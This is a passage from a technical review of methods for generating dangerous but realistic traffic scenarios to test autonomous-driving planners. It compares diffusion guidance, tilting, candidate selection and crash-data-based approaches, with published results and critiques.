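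Beyond all the recordings, the network has nothing to average, so its output depends on how it happens to extrapolate. *Smoothing Dark Areas in Molecular Latent Diffusion* (2026) measured this in a model that generates molecules. The model decoded 99.8% of encoded molecules into stable, connected ones, but only 2.3% after random noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 was added to the latents. A traffic model would probably degrade more gradually, because trajectories tolerate small errors better than molecules, which a single wrong bond can ruin.

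A decoder without a vehicle model may also generate trajectories that break physical limits. In *Evaluating Physical Consistency and Plausibility in Generative Scenario Models for Autonomous Driving*, Mammen, Kayatas and Wagner (2026) argue that a network has difficulty learning limits such as tyre grip from data alone. They propose comparing the share of generated trajectories that stay within set limits on acceleration and sideways jerk with the share of recorded trajectories that do. STRIVE's bicycle model prevents some of these faults. When Rempe and colleagues removed it, however, samples from the traffic model left the drivable area less often (7.2% instead of 10.6%) and collided less often (3.7% instead of 5.6%).

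Testers can try to detect unfamiliar latents instead of relying on the prior. Notin, Hernández-Lobato and Gal (2021), in *Improving black-box optimization in VAE latent space using decoder uncertainty*, switched off random parts of the decoder and measured how much the resulting versions disagreed about the output. High disagreement suggests the decoder had little training data nearby. In a search for mathematical formulas, 77% of the results were valid without any filter. The figure was 76% after rejecting latents improbable under the prior, and 98% after rejecting those with high disagreement.

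The prior was more useful in another of their tests, which used a decoder that always outputs chemically valid molecules. An unrestricted search reached record scores, but only 1% of its best molecules passed quality checks for problems such as instability. Filtering by the prior raised this to 82%. Filtering by disagreement raised it to 89% and gave better scores than filtering by the prior. The bicycle model in STRIVE offers a guarantee similar to the decoder's, because every output is a path that a car could steer, however badly the latents match real driving.

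## Steering or resampling a learned traffic model

STRIVE searches a learned traffic model for a single scenario in which the planner crashes. A tester can also sample scenarios from the model at random, as in ordinary traffic simulation, but make dangerous ones more likely. This is appealing because every scenario starts with a reasonable probability under the model, so the dangerous ones should not involve strange driving.

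### Raising the odds of danger

Let p(x) be the probability that the model gives scenario x, and J(x) a score for how dangerous x is. The shifted distribution is

q(x) ∝ p(x) · exp(k · J(x)),

where k sets the strength of the shift and ∝ means that the products are rescaled to add up to 1. Statisticians call this exponential tilting.

Suppose a dangerous cut-in has probability 0.001 and J = 1, and everything else has J = 0. After tilting, the cut-in has probability

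0.001 · e^k / (0.001 · e^k + 0.999).

At k = 5 this is about 13%, and at k = 10 about 96%. A scenario with p = 0 stays at zero for any k, so in theory tilting can't produce anything the model rules out.

The worst distribution in a Kullback-Leibler ball, described earlier, has the same form. *VaLoP* (2026), a paper on steering diffusion models, describes the tilted distribution q as the one that maximises the average danger score minus KL(q‖p)/k. Among all distributions with the same average danger score, q is therefore the closest to p in KL divergence.

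For exact samples from q, the importance weights described earlier are proportional to exp(−k · J). *Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (2020) estimates failure rates with a related technique, increasing the tilt in stages so that each distribution overlaps with the previous one. Most of the methods below instead keep the most dangerous sample they find, so their collision rates don't estimate how likely crashes are.

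Tilting works less well when J also rewards severity. Suppose a pointless high-speed swerve has probability 10⁻⁹ under the model but J = 3, because the impact is harder. Above k = 6.9 the swerve becomes more common than the cut-in, and at k = 10 it is nearly 500 times as common. *A Mathematical Introduction to Diffusion Models* (2026) warns more generally that a large k risks "reward hacking", meaning samples that score well for the wrong reasons.

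*CtRL-Sim* (Rowe, Girgis and colleagues, 2024) applies the formula to traffic almost directly. Its network, trained on Waymo logs, predicts how the rest of a vehicle's drive will score, with separate scores for reaching the goal, hitting other vehicles and hitting the road edge. To make a driver reckless, the program tilts the predicted collision score towards bad outcomes, draws a score, then draws an action that fits it. If the predictions are accurate, the result is close to the exact tilt.

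### How guided diffusion approximates the formula

At each denoising step, a diffusion model's network looks at the noisy trajectory x_t, predicts the clean trajectory x̂₀ behind it, and removes some of the noise. Guidance adds a push towards danger:

x̃₀ = x̂₀ + α · Σ_t · ∇J(x̂₀).

Here ∇J is the direction of change in x_t that raises the danger score fastest, Σ_t is the noise variance at that step, and α sets the strength. *End-to-end Conditional Diffusion for Realistic and Controllable Visual Traffic Scenario Generation* (2026) still uses a close variant.

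Sampling exactly from q would require a different push, the gradient of

log E[exp(k · J(x₀)) | x_t].

The expectation covers every clean trajectory that x_t could still turn into, so computing it at each step takes too much computation. Most programs instead evaluate J once, at the prediction x̂₀, which is roughly the average of those trajectories. This introduces an error that *Stitched Value Model for Diffusion Alignment* (2026) calls the Jensen gap, and it can be large. If a car could still pass the ego vehicle on either side, the average path runs through the ego vehicle, and J registers a crash that occurs on neither of the possible paths.

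Dandapanthula and Boffi (2026), in *Are we really tilting?*, worked out what this kind of shortcut does when p is Gaussian and the score falls with the squared distance from a target. Suppose the gap that drivers leave when they cut in averages 30 m, with a standard deviation of 5 m, and J = −(gap − 10)², so that a 10 m gap scores highest. With k = 0.04, their formulas give:

| | Average gap | Standard deviation | Share of ordinary cut-ins with a gap this small |
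|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary traffic | 30 m | 5 m | 1 in 2 |
| Exact tilt | 16.7 m | 2.9 m | about 1 in 260 |
| Shortcut | 8.5 m | 1.8 m | about 1 in 120,000 |

The shortcut overshoots even the 10 m gap that the score was meant to favour and makes the scenarios more alike. Averaging over more samples at each step corrects this only slowly. Dandapanthula and Boffi propose weakening the push while the trajectory is still very noisy, which removes the error in the simplest Gaussian cases. They tested this on images and simple artificial data, not on traffic.

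The push also follows only the local slope of J, so it has trouble moving samples between separate behaviours, such as yielding at a junction and pulling out. In an example with two equally likely clusters and a score that is flat within each, half the guided samples ended up in the low-scoring cluster, however strong the guidance. Generating n samples and keeping the highest-scoring one reaches the high-scoring cluster with probability 1 − 2⁻ⁿ, or 97% for n = 5.

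For testing, the most serious difference is that guidance doesn't rule out impossible scenarios. The formula multiplies by p, so any trajectory with zero probability under p keeps zero probability. Guidance adds a push, which can move a trajectory to where p is zero. The network can correct this early in the process, but near the end there is little noise left to remove, so it mostly keeps the effect of the push. The network has also been trained only on noisy versions of real trajectories, so it has to extrapolate after a strong push. *RiskFlow* (2026) saves time by generating the vehicles' actions in a single step, which leaves no later steps to correct a bad push.

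### Safe-Sim and AdvDiffuser

*Safe-Sim* (Chang, Pittaluga and colleagues, 2024) trained a diffusion model on nuScenes and guided it with a two-part score. One part draws an adversary towards the ego vehicle and controls their relative speed and time to collision. The other keeps all the simulated vehicles on their routes and away from each other. Every vehicle replans twice a second, so they all react to the ego vehicle and to one another. Each time, the program generates several trajectories per vehicle and keeps the one with the best score.

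Against STRIVE's rule-based planner on nuScenes, Safe-Sim caused collisions in 43.2% of scenes, compared with 36.4% for STRIVE. These percentages would fit a test set of 44 scenes, so the difference would be three crashes. The adversary left the road in 11.4% of scenes with either method. Safe-Sim's simulated driving was much closer to recorded driving, with a realism distance of 0.38 compared with 0.85 for STRIVE. On nuPlan, without retraining, Safe-Sim caused collisions in 80% of scenes and had a realism distance of 0.27.

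That realism score compares histograms of acceleration and jerk for all vehicles except the ego vehicle, so in a busy scene the adversary contributes only a small part of it. The score can also stay the same despite obvious faults. When Chang and colleagues removed the hand-written penalties that keep vehicles on their routes and apart from each other, the collision rate rose from 23.9% to 53.5% and the rate at which the adversary left the road rose from 13.8% to 23.1%, but the realism score stayed at 0.58. Some of Safe-Sim's plausibility therefore comes from these penalties rather than from the learned model.

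Chang and colleagues also tested five planners, four of which collided more often with the ordinary simulated vehicles than with the adversary. PDM-Closed, for example, hit the adversary in 26.9% of scenes and other vehicles in 50.7%. A planner may swerve away from the adversary into another vehicle, but the ordinary traffic may also drive badly. The failures the paper describes include adversaries that hit another car before reaching the ego vehicle, and collisions that are not the planner's fault.

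One of Safe-Sim's options shows how strongly the learned model pulls trajectories back towards normal driving. The program uses simple rules to generate a path aimed at a particular type of collision, adds some noise to it, and lets the diffusion model remove the noise. Used directly, the rule-based paths caused collisions in 26.8% of cases, with a peak sideways acceleration of 17.5 m/s² (the paper's table gives the unit as m/s³, presumably by mistake), which is more than ordinary tyres can provide. Adding noise for a fifth of the diffusion steps and then removing it cut the peak to 2.3 m/s² and the collision rate by nearly half, to 14.6%.

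Xie, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *AdvDiffuser*, combine diffusion with a latent space like STRIVE's. The diffusion model generates latent vectors, and a decoder with a bicycle model turns them into trajectories. A separate, smaller network learns to predict future collisions with the ego vehicle, and its gradient steers the generation toward them. To attack a new planner, the tester only has to adjust this smaller network. The simulated vehicles keep replanning during the run, so they react too.

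On nuScenes, a rule-based planner collided in 11.0% of AdvDiffuser's scenarios, 10.3% of STRIVE's and 18.5% of AdvSim's, compared with 8.5% of scenes under log replay. AdvDiffuser's traffic was slightly closer to the recordings than STRIVE's, with a Jensen-Shannon divergence of 0.025 against 0.026. The collision rates are consistent with 426 test scenes, which would mean AdvDiffuser produced only three more crashes than STRIVE and eleven more than replay. Replayed cars can't brake in response to the planner, so the comparison with replay doesn't isolate the effect of the guidance. The planner's crash rate in the same simulated traffic without guidance would show how much danger the guidance adds.

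### CAT and SEAL choose among predicted futures

A tester can avoid gradients altogether by asking a trajectory predictor for many possible futures and picking a dangerous one. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *CAT*, do this with scenes from the Waymo data, mainly to train driving agents. For a chosen opponent, an existing predictor called DenseTNT proposes 32 eight-second futures, each with a probability P_i. The program compares them with the ego vehicle's five most recent runs through the same scene and gives each future the score

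P_i · Σ_j P_j · c_ij.

P_j is the probability of ego run j under the current driving policy. The term c_ij is 0.99^s if the two vehicles would touch at time step s, and zero otherwise. The program selects the future with the highest score. This amounts to a tilt with J equal to the logarithm of the collision probability and k = 1, except that the program takes the peak of q instead of sampling from it.

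If the five ego runs are equally likely and we ignore the small discount for late collisions, a future with a probability of 20% that collides with the ego vehicle in one run scores 0.04. A future with a probability of 1% that collides with it in all five scores 0.01, so CAT selects the more probable one. This is an improvement on looking only for the worst crash, but probability matters only among futures that cause a collision. If only one of the 32 futures does, CAT selects it even if its probability is one in a million, because the others all score zero.

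After CAT altered 100 test scenes, the ego vehicle crashed in 91% of them when it replayed its log, 86% when an IDM controller drove it, and 69% when an agent trained by reinforcement learning drove it. STRIVE's figures were 85%, 82% and 66%, and it took about two and a half minutes per scene, compared with three seconds for CAT. The IDM controller crashed in 34% of the scenes before any alteration, so CAT's changes account for only part of the 86%. Zhang and colleagues report no realism score.

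The opponent in CAT follows the selected path whatever the ego vehicle does, and its attack depends on the ego vehicle driving roughly as it did in earlier runs. *SEAL* (Stoler, Navarro and colleagues, 2025) adds a reactive opponent and a different score. It uses the same 32 candidates, but a trained network predicts how close each would come to a collision and how far it would make the ego vehicle depart from its previous path. A candidate that forces the ego vehicle to brake hard can therefore score well without a crash. The score leaves out P_i, so likely candidates get no advantage over unlikely ones.

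The opponent follows the selected path until shortly before the moment of greatest risk. It then switches to a policy that performs a sequence of one-second manoeuvres, choosing each one based on the current situation. Stoler and colleagues call these manoeuvres skills and describe them as human-like, but extracted them from simulated cars driven by the IDM. The dangerous skills come from the moments before those cars crashed or nearly crashed, and human drivers may get into such situations quite differently.

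Stoler and colleagues compared the two methods on Waymo scenes. Their realism distance covers the opponent's turning, acceleration and road departures, so it is more informative than an average over all vehicles.

| | Recorded scenes | CAT | SEAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes, ego vehicle replays its log | 0% | 82% | 68% |
| Crashes, trained agent drives | 21% | 46% | 50% |
| Realism distance | 0.056 | 0.167 | 0.108 |
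| Average collision speed | 2.8 m/s | 4.1 m/s | 3.0 m/s |

The agent was trained without adversarial scenarios. SEAL caused fewer crashes than CAT when the ego vehicle only replayed its log, but about as many when the ego vehicle could respond, as expected since SEAL's opponent also responds. Most of SEAL's gain in realism came from gentler acceleration.

In the same paper, Stoler and colleagues tested whether realistic scenarios make better training material. They trained driving agents on each kind of scenario and tested them on 100 difficult, unaltered recorded scenes. Agents trained with SEAL reached their goal in 38% of these scenes, compared with 28% for agents trained without adversarial scenarios and 24% for those trained with CAT. With only four training runs per method, the small gap between CAT and training without adversarial scenarios may be chance. All these agents drive badly,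 so the result may not carry over to a good planner.

### SaFeR chooses one small movement at a time

Some traffic models generate motion in small units called tokens, much as a language model generates text. In SaFeR, each token is a combination of one of 63 accelerations between −5 and 5 m/s² and one of 63 turning rates. The model gives each of the 3,969 combinations a probability, and a bicycle model computes the resulting motion. Cui and colleagues trained it on the Waymo data. Twice a second, the program chooses a token for the adversary as follows:

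1. It keeps the 20 tokens that the traffic model rates as most likely.
2. It computes where each token would take the adversary.
3. A second network estimates whether the ego vehicle could still avoid a collision from the resulting situation.
4. Among the tokens that leave a way out, the program chooses the one that brings the adversary closest to the ego vehicle. If none does, it chooses the one that comes nearest to restoring a way out.

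In terms of the formula, SaFeR replaces p by a yes-or-no rule. All 20 tokens are equally acceptable and the rest are forbidden.

The network in step 3 learned from 300,000 simulated interactions. It estimates the worst violation the ego vehicle would have if it drove as well as possible. A violation means the gap between the two vehicles closes almost completely. The situations with no violation form the region in which a collision is still avoidable.

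On 1,000 scenes from the Waymo data, SaFeR caused collisions in 76.1% when the ego vehicle replayed its log. When Diffusion Planner drove instead, it solved 86.5% of the scenarios. Without the network in step 3, the collision rate was 82.7%, but the planner solved only 52.7%. So the avoidability check lowers the collision rate slightly and removes many scenarios in which the collision was unavoidable. On nuPlan, SaFeR's collision rate was 75.7% and the planner solved 80.1%.

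Some of this success may be circular, because Diffusion Planner also drove the ego vehicle in part of the data used to train the network to judge what is avoidable. The high solution rate also means the scenarios were not very hard for this planner, although three out of four led to a collision when the ego vehicle replayed its logged trajectory. The adversary can at least adapt to a reacting ego vehicle, since it chooses a new token every half second.

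Cui and colleagues also varied the number of tokens kept in step 1. The last two columns give the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the adversary's driving and the recordings.

| Tokens kept | Collisions | Solved by Diffusion Planner | Speed divergence | Acceleration divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20.3% | 90.1% | 0.153 | 0.471 |
| 20 | 76.1% | 86.5% | 0.161 | 0.499 |
| 50 | 79.4% | 81.7% | 0.495 | 0.630 |
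| 100 | 80.5% | 80.1% | 0.517 | 0.796 |

Raising the limit from 10 to 20 tokens nearly quadruples the collision rate with almost no loss of realism, but raising it to 50 adds only 3 more points and triples the speed divergence. A limit of 20 is clearly the best of the four, but Cui and colleagues chose it using these results, so another dataset or traffic model might need a different limit.

The paper says that this limit guarantees realistic tokens. I think that claim is too strong, because the limit depends on a token's rank rather than its probability. On an empty straight road, the model might give 99.9% of the probability to ten tokens, and the twentieth could then be extremely unlikely. Small deviations also add up. If the 20 tokens cluster around the most likely one, they allow turning rates of up to about 0.1 radians per second to either side. At 10 m/s, a car that turns at that rate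 for two seconds moves 2 m sideways, more than half the width of a lane. Turning slightly towards the ego vehicle at every opportunity is much less typical than making any one of those turns. The model takes the earlier tokens into account and may give more probability to steering back, but the program can keep choosing the most dangerous of the 20.

### What more danger costs in realism

The table gives the main results for the five methods. The figures come from each method's own paper, except CAT's realism distance, which Stoler and colleagues measured. Lower realism figures mean more realistic traffic, but the papers measure realism differently, and only the figures for CAT and SEAL are comparable.

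| Method | Data | Ego vehicle | Collisions | Realism | What reacts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe-Sim | nuScenes | rule-based planner | 43.2% | 0.38 | all vehicles |
| AdvDiffuser | nuScenes | rule-based planner | 11.0% | 0.025 | all vehicles |
| CAT | Waymo | trained agent | 69% | 0.167 | nothing |
| SEAL | Waymo | trained agent | 50% | 0.108 | the adversary, near the end |
| SaFeR | Waymo | log replay | 76.1% | 0.161 (speed), 0.499 (acceleration) | the adversary |

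A single row of results can't show whether a method is good, because each method has a setting that trades realism for danger. SaFeR would generate more dangerous scenarios with 100 tokens than with 10. In Safe-Sim, doubling the weight on time to collision from 1 to 2 raised the collision rate from 53.6% to 60.7% and worsened the realism score from 0.79 to 0.81 (lower is better).

Phoolari, Kara and colleagues (2026), in *Proposal-Conditioned Latent Diffusion for Closed-Loop Traffic Scenario Generation*, measured the tradeoff more fully. Their diffusion model, trained on the Waymo data, starts from a trajectory predictor's forecasts instead of pure noise, so it needs only a few denoising steps. All the simulated vehicles replan ten times a second. The guidance is modeled on a pursuit game, alternately adjusting the adversary's plan to make things worse for the ego vehicle and the ego vehicle's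 plan to escape. They ran 100 scenarios at three guidance strengths, raising the weight on pursuit and the size of each adjustment together.

| Weight on pursuit | Collisions with the adversary | Adversary leaves the road | Realism distance | Impact speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18.9% | 2.8% | 0.53 | 4.2 m/s |
| 30 | 33.6% | 3.9% | 0.58 | 6.1 m/s |
| 60 | 47.8% | 5.8% | 0.66 | 7.8 m/s |

Each setting that produced more collisions also produced more off-road driving and less realistic motion. The realism distance without guidance, measured on a larger set of scenes, was 0.46. Collisions and road departures rose by similar factors, 2.5 and 2.1, so the stronger setting did more than add a few absurd scenarios to an otherwise sound set. The crashes also became more violent, as in the example where a large k favours the high-speed swerve.

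Comparing methods by these curves would be fairer than comparing their best collision rates. A tester could fix a collision rate and use one realism score to find which method produces the most realistic adversary at that rate.

### The model knows least about crashes

Even if a program samples from q perfectly, tilting magnifies the parts of the model's estimate that are based on the fewest logged examples.

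The collisions that learned models produce without any tilt show how bad the estimate can be. In Phoolari and colleagues' unguided traffic, 4.8% of vehicles collided at least once in eight seconds of simulation. At 25 miles an hour, the human benchmark used earlier gives about one injury crash per five million eight-second drives. Even if minor bumps were a hundred times as common as injury crashes, the simulated rate would be more than two thousand times too high. Rowe and colleagues found a collision rate of 5.8% for their model, compared with 2.8% when vehicles repeated their recorded actions in the same simulator.

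Nearly all of these collisions must therefore be errors. The model may have failed to make a car brake, or it may have copied faulty labels, which Cornelisse found in 4.2% of recorded trajectories. If J is 1 for every collision, a tilt with k = 5 raises a collision rate of 4.8% to 88%. The tilt raises the rates of false and realistic collisions by the same factor, so the proportion of collisions that are false stays the same. A vehicle that drifts into its neighbour because of a modelling error becomes a common test case, and it counts as likely under p.

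The opposite error is harder to notice. If the logs contain no drivers who fall asleep or enter a motorway in the wrong direction, the model may give such behaviour almost no probability, and no reasonable value of k will make it likely. CAT has a stricter limit because it can only select from its 32 candidates.

A model can also perform much worse on scenes from outside its training data. Before any search for danger, SaFeR's traffic model scored 0.773 on Waymo's realism measure for Waymo scenes but 0.676 for nuPlan scenes. The adversary's speed and acceleration divergences were nearly the same on both datasets, so a tester who looked only at those would have missed the drop in realism.

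More data on dangerous situations would help, but most of what is available is simulated. After Rowe and colleagues trained their model further on simulated adversarial scenes, the tilt had a stronger effect on how vehicles behaved, which suggests that the logs alone contained too few examples of bad driving. But the added scenes came from another generator, so they don't show how people crash.

*Safety-Critical Scenarios Emerge from Initial Scenes* (2026) tries to avoid the problem by keeping the vehicles' driving policies fixed, so that no driver deliberately pursues the ego vehicle. Instead, it uses reinforcement learning to train a diffusion model to generate starting scenes that lead to danger. But the starting positions and speeds can become implausible, and the policies may have to drive from situations that were rare in their training.

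## Whether ordinary recorded traffic is the right target

Most of the methods above judge realism by resemblance to the logs. Nearly all recorded driving is uneventful, so a tester who requires this resemblance may throw out the dangerous events the test was meant to find. Suppose a tester discards every scenario less typical than 99.9% of recorded traffic. The invented planner A crashes when the car ahead brakes at full force just after cutting in, which happens in 1 in 10,000 scenarios. All of those scenarios could fall within the discarded 0.1%, and planner A would then pass without a crash.

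*"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (2022) argues that self-driving cars are hard to make safe fundamentally because dangerous events are rare and traffic can vary in an enormous number of ways. Software that keeps only the most likely behaviour makes the problem worse. The baseline in *Controllable risk scenario generation from human crash data for autonomous vehicle testing* (2025), for example, is a trajectory predictor that keeps only its six most likely futures, which leaves rare dangerous ones underrepresented.

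Without examples of real crashes, a tester also has no good way to decide how far from ordinary driving is too far. In *Realistic Extreme Behavior Generation for Improved AV Testing*, Dyro, Foutter and colleagues (2024) made 505 collisions from collision-free logs by slightly changing the internal weights of a trajectory predictor until a forecast car hit another vehicle. They counted the result as realistic if the weights stayed within a fixed distance of their trained values. They chose that distance by adjusting it by eye on ten scenes until each contained a mild collision. They therefore based the limit on realism on what was needed to produce crashes, and had no recorded crash to check it against.

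The objection is correct about logs, but it doesn't show that realism is the wrong goal. Real crashes belong to the data distribution even if a particular dataset contains none. We can write the distribution as a mixture,

p = (1 − ε) · p_N + ε · p_S,

where p_N is nominal traffic, p_S is safety-critical traffic and ε is the share of scenarios that are safety-critical. A tester who can estimate p_S separately can draw as many dangerous scenarios as the test needs and bring in ε afterwards. If 1 in 1,000 scenarios is dangerous and a planner crashes in 2% of those, they contribute two crashes per 100,000 scenarios. The difficulty is that p_S has to be learned from very few examples.

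### Learning from real near misses

Gong and colleagues, at the self-driving company Waabi and three universities, tried this with about 500 real examples. They searched driving logs for events such as abrupt cut-ins and hard braking, and kept 20 seconds of each. They added about 10,000 other recordings from real logs and about 10,000 simulated scenarios, in which a program makes one car cut in or brake hard while a learned model drives the rest of the traffic.

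Their method, Conditional Flow-VAE, starts with the same kind of traffic model as STRIVE, which decodes trajectories from latent variables. They trained it on ordinary and dangerous scenarios together and then froze it. A second network, called a flow, learned only from the dangerous scenarios. For each one, the program draws ordinary latents Z₀ from the prior, which uses only the past and the map. It also takes latents Z₁ from the encoder, which uses the dangerous future as well. The flow learns a velocity v that carries Z₀ to Z₁, by minimising

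‖(Z₁ − Z₀) − v(Z_t, t)‖², where Z_t = t · Z₁ + (1 − t) · Z₀.

To generate a scenario, the program draws latents of ordinary driving, moves them along v in small steps from t = 0 to t = 1, and decodes the result. The flow moves latents towards those of known dangerous driving and doesn't need a planner, whereas STRIVE moves them towards whatever brings a vehicle close to the planner.

Stopping the flow early gives a milder scenario. For example, if one latent number describes how hard a car brakes, from about 0 for gentle braking to about 3 for an emergency stop, a flow from 0.2 to 3 passes through 1.6 at the halfway point, which should decode to fairly firm braking. But as in STRIVE, these intermediate latents may not match any recording. Gong and colleagues found that the decoded trajectories get steadily closer to the recorded dangerous ones as t increases, but they didn't test whether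 the halfway trajectories are realistic. The tester can also give the flow one of three labels for how dangerous the scenario should be.

They held out a fifth of the real dangerous scenarios, about 100, for testing. For comparison, they ran STRIVE's search on their own traffic model, so the two methods differed only in how they chose the latents. The divergences in the table measure how much the generated motion differs from the held-out recordings, so lower is better.

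| Method | Near misses | Road users that collide | Median time to collision | Average distance from recording | Acceleration divergence | Jerk divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic model alone | 22.9% | 0.7% | 2.93 s | 5.71 m | 0.101 | 0.017 |
| Traffic model trained only on dangerous scenarios | 31.2% | 0.8% | 3.78 s | 7.32 m | 0.136 | 0.019 |
| STRIVE | 30.2% | 7.0% | 1.89 s | 7.22 m | 0.151 | 0.013 |
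| Conditional Flow-VAE | 45.8% | 1.6% | 2.19 s | 6.51 m | 0.131 | 0.021 |

The percentages are consistent with a test set of 96 scenes, with 44 near misses for the flow and 29 for STRIVE. Chance alone would seldom produce a gap that large. STRIVE did better on jerk and had a shorter median time to collision.

The comparison favours the flow in two ways. First, a near miss is defined as a time to collision below three seconds with the closest vehicle ahead, so a threat from the side may not count. Second, Gong and colleagues treat collisions as a fault because none of the real recordings contain one, whereas STRIVE is designed to cause them. If the median time to collision is 1.89 seconds, at least half the scenes should count as near misses, but STRIVE's near-miss figure is 30.2%, so the two measures probably cover different sets of scenes.

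The most surprising result is in the first row of the table, where the traffic model alone, with nothing pushing it towards danger, came closest to the recordings on both distance and acceleration, even though every recording shows a dangerous scene. These measures, like Safe-Sim's realism score, are averaged over all the vehicles, so we can learn little from them about the one that causes the danger.

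If the aim is to match p_S, the best near-miss rate is the one in the recorded scenes. Gong and colleagues instead treat a higher rate as better, and they don't report the recorded rate. Because the data is private, other groups can't calculate it or repeat the test.

### How much simulated danger to add

Gong and colleagues also trained the flow on different mixtures of real and simulated dangerous scenarios, keeping the traffic model the same.

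| Share of real scenarios in training | Near misses | Median time to collision | Acceleration divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 39.5% | 3.05 s | 0.166 |
| 10% | 39.6% | 2.94 s | 0.151 |
| 20% | 45.8% | 2.36 s | 0.139 |
| 40% | 58.3% | 1.95 s | 0.146 |
| 60% | 58.3% | 2.57 s | 0.136 |
| 100% | 35.4% | 5.08 s | 0.152 |

Training on real data alone produced the fewest near misses, probably because about 400 examples are too few. Training on simulated data alone produced slightly more, but with the least realistic accelerations. Mixtures with moderate shares of each did best, though the test set is too small to determine the best share more precisely.

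Adding simulated data brings a useful improvement, but it weakens the claim that the flow learned from real danger. Even when 40% of the examples are real, most of what the flow learns about dangerous driving comes from simulated cars programmed to cut in or brake.

### Learning from real crashes

Near misses show how people get into danger and escape from it, but crashes may develop differently. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* uses reconstructed trajectories of real crashes from SHRP2, a large American study of everyday driving. These crashes are too few and too uneven to train a generator directly, so the paper's program, CrashSim, keeps them in a library and looks up a similar one for each ordinary scene. The relative motion and timing of that crash then guide a diffusion model trained on normal traffic.

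The paper divides the run-up to a crash into stages, including an emergency response, when the driver brakes or swerves. This stage made up 32% of the sequence in real crashes, 22% in CrashSim's, and 12% when the program ran without the library. When the paper retested STRIVE and LD-Scene, their vehicles showed little emergency response and mostly kept accelerating into the conflict, whereas drivers in the real crashes braked harder as the impact approached. This is a more specific fault than a poor average realism score. But the real crashes used for comparison appear to come from the same collection as the library, which would give CrashSim an advantage.

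Realistic simulated crashes need a realistic mix of crash types as well as realistic motion. CrashSim uses a vision-language model, which can interpret an image of the scene, to choose the vehicle and the type of conflict. The model is given official US statistics on crash types. About 9% of the resulting crashes would have to change category to match the real proportions, compared with 28% without the model. Lane-change crashes were still too common because the original scenes contain many cars in adjacent lanes.

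*CrashDojo* (Jing, Tang and colleagues, 2026) uses crash statistics but no crash trajectories. Its program ranks possible combinations of vehicle and manoeuvre by how well accident data supports them, fixes its choice before the simulation starts, and steers an ordinary traffic model to carry it out. On 200 scenes with five planners, it produced fewer road departures and collisions with bystanders than Safe-Sim. It produced collisions with the ego vehicle about as often or more often in three of four groups of tests.

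In this design, accident data determines which road users make which maneuvers, while ordinary driving events help determine how strongly the program perturbs their trajectories. The program is also designed to keep braking below 6 m/s², which is gentler than many real emergency stops, so the objection to using ordinary traffic still partly applies.

### Scoring danger against recorded crashes

*RCG* uses crashes only to choose among trajectories that a predictor has proposed. Its crash data come from roughly 1,000 surveillance videos of traffic accidents. Vision software estimated each vehicle's position, and the researchers then removed poor reconstructions and unavoidable collisions by hand. This left 144 crash scenarios with 385 trajectories, which they labelled by role and manoeuvre.

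Judging by the labels, many attack methods seem to imitate the wrong kind of bad driving. Of 117 manoeuvres labelled unsafe, the driver failed to react in 83 and swerved in only 20. The sample is biased because the researchers preferred scenes with subtle behaviour. Still, a typical search for the worst case produces a driver who pursues the ego vehicle rather than one who fails to notice it.

A neural network then learned to turn trajectories into short lists of numbers, so that safe, neutral and unsafe behaviour ended up in different regions. It trained first on Waymo logs, which the program labelled automatically by comparing how dangerous a road user's actual motion was with how dangerous continuing at constant speed would have been. Driving that made the situation more dangerous was labelled unsafe. The network then trained further on the crash trajectories.

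To alter a scene, the program takes 32 candidate futures for the adversary and keeps the six that come closest to the ego vehicle's earlier runs. It then picks the one most similar to known unsafe behaviour. This similarity score can replace the original score in both CAT and SEAL.

| Scoring method | Trained agents succeed | Log replay succeeds | Acceleration distance from logs |
|---|---|---|---|
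| CAT, original score | 32.1% | 18% | 0.291 |
| CAT, crash-based score | 39.2% | 49% | 0.281 |
| SEAL, original score | 33.2% | 32% | 0.160 |
| SEAL, crash-based score | 39.1% | 47% | 0.117 |

The crash-based scenarios are easier to survive, and their accelerations are closer to those in the recordings, especially with SEAL. But the recordings show ordinary driving, so similar accelerations can't show that the adversaries behave like drivers in real crashes. The crash-based scenarios also contain more near misses and glancing collisions, and fewer direct hits, which is better evidence of realistic crash behavior.

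Scenarios that are less dangerous can still be better for training. *RCG* reports an average relative gain of 9.2% in the success rate of agents trained on its scenarios. The rate rose from 36.8% to 40.4% for CAT and from 39.8% to 42.8% for SEAL. Crash rates hardly changed, and the agents succeeded more often mainly because they left the road less.

On unaltered recordings, the improvement ranged from zero to 3.7 percentage points, which is within the variation between training runs. The crash videos seem to have helped, because without them the average success rate with SEAL was 38.4%, slightly below SEAL's original score.

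### Finding risky scenes without altering them

A tester can avoid having to judge whether scenarios are plausible by using only real recordings and selecting the riskiest. *SafeShift* (Stoler, Navarro and colleagues, 2023) did this with about 170,000 Waymo scenes and also considered what would have happened if a driver had not reacted.

Suppose a car travelling at 15 m/s slows gently for a stationary queue 60 m ahead. The log shows nothing dangerous, but at constant speed the car would have reached the queue in four seconds, so the scene required an attentive driver. Stoler and colleagues project each road user's motion along its lane at constant speed and score the risk with measures such as time to collision. They also score the recorded motion and use the higher of the two scores for each road user.

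They trained two trajectory predictors on the lower-scoring 80% of scenes and tested them on the rest. For MTR, the better predictor, the average number of collisions between a forecast and the recorded paths of other road users rose from 0.044 to 0.100. Its average displacement error rose only from 0.72 m to 0.74 m, so a test based only on distance would not have shown the change.

Part of that rise may not come from the predictor. The risk score counts recorded collisions, which in Waymo data are mostly labelling errors, so selecting for high scores also selects for bad labels. The collision rate of the recorded trajectories themselves rose from 0.005 to 0.017.

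Risky scenes may also be harder for any predictor, even one trained on similar scenes. Stoler and colleagues compared their split with a random one, but the two used different test scenes. Testing both versions of the predictor on the same risky scenes would separate the effect of unfamiliarity from that of difficulty.

Selecting from unaltered recordings also leaves most of the rarity problem unsolved, because the riskiest fifth of a dataset without real crashes still contains none. Selection works well for predictors, which need only a recorded past and future, but a planner that departs from the recorded path still needs simulated traffic that reacts to it.

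### When a shift is deliberate

Some tests deliberately go outside the distribution of recorded driving. They are valid if the perturbation represents something that really occurs and the tester's claim is about it.

For example, adding position noise to a trajectory can produce motion that no car could follow. The result can still show how a planner copes with tracking errors if the noise resembles real tracking errors, but not how the planner handles other drivers.

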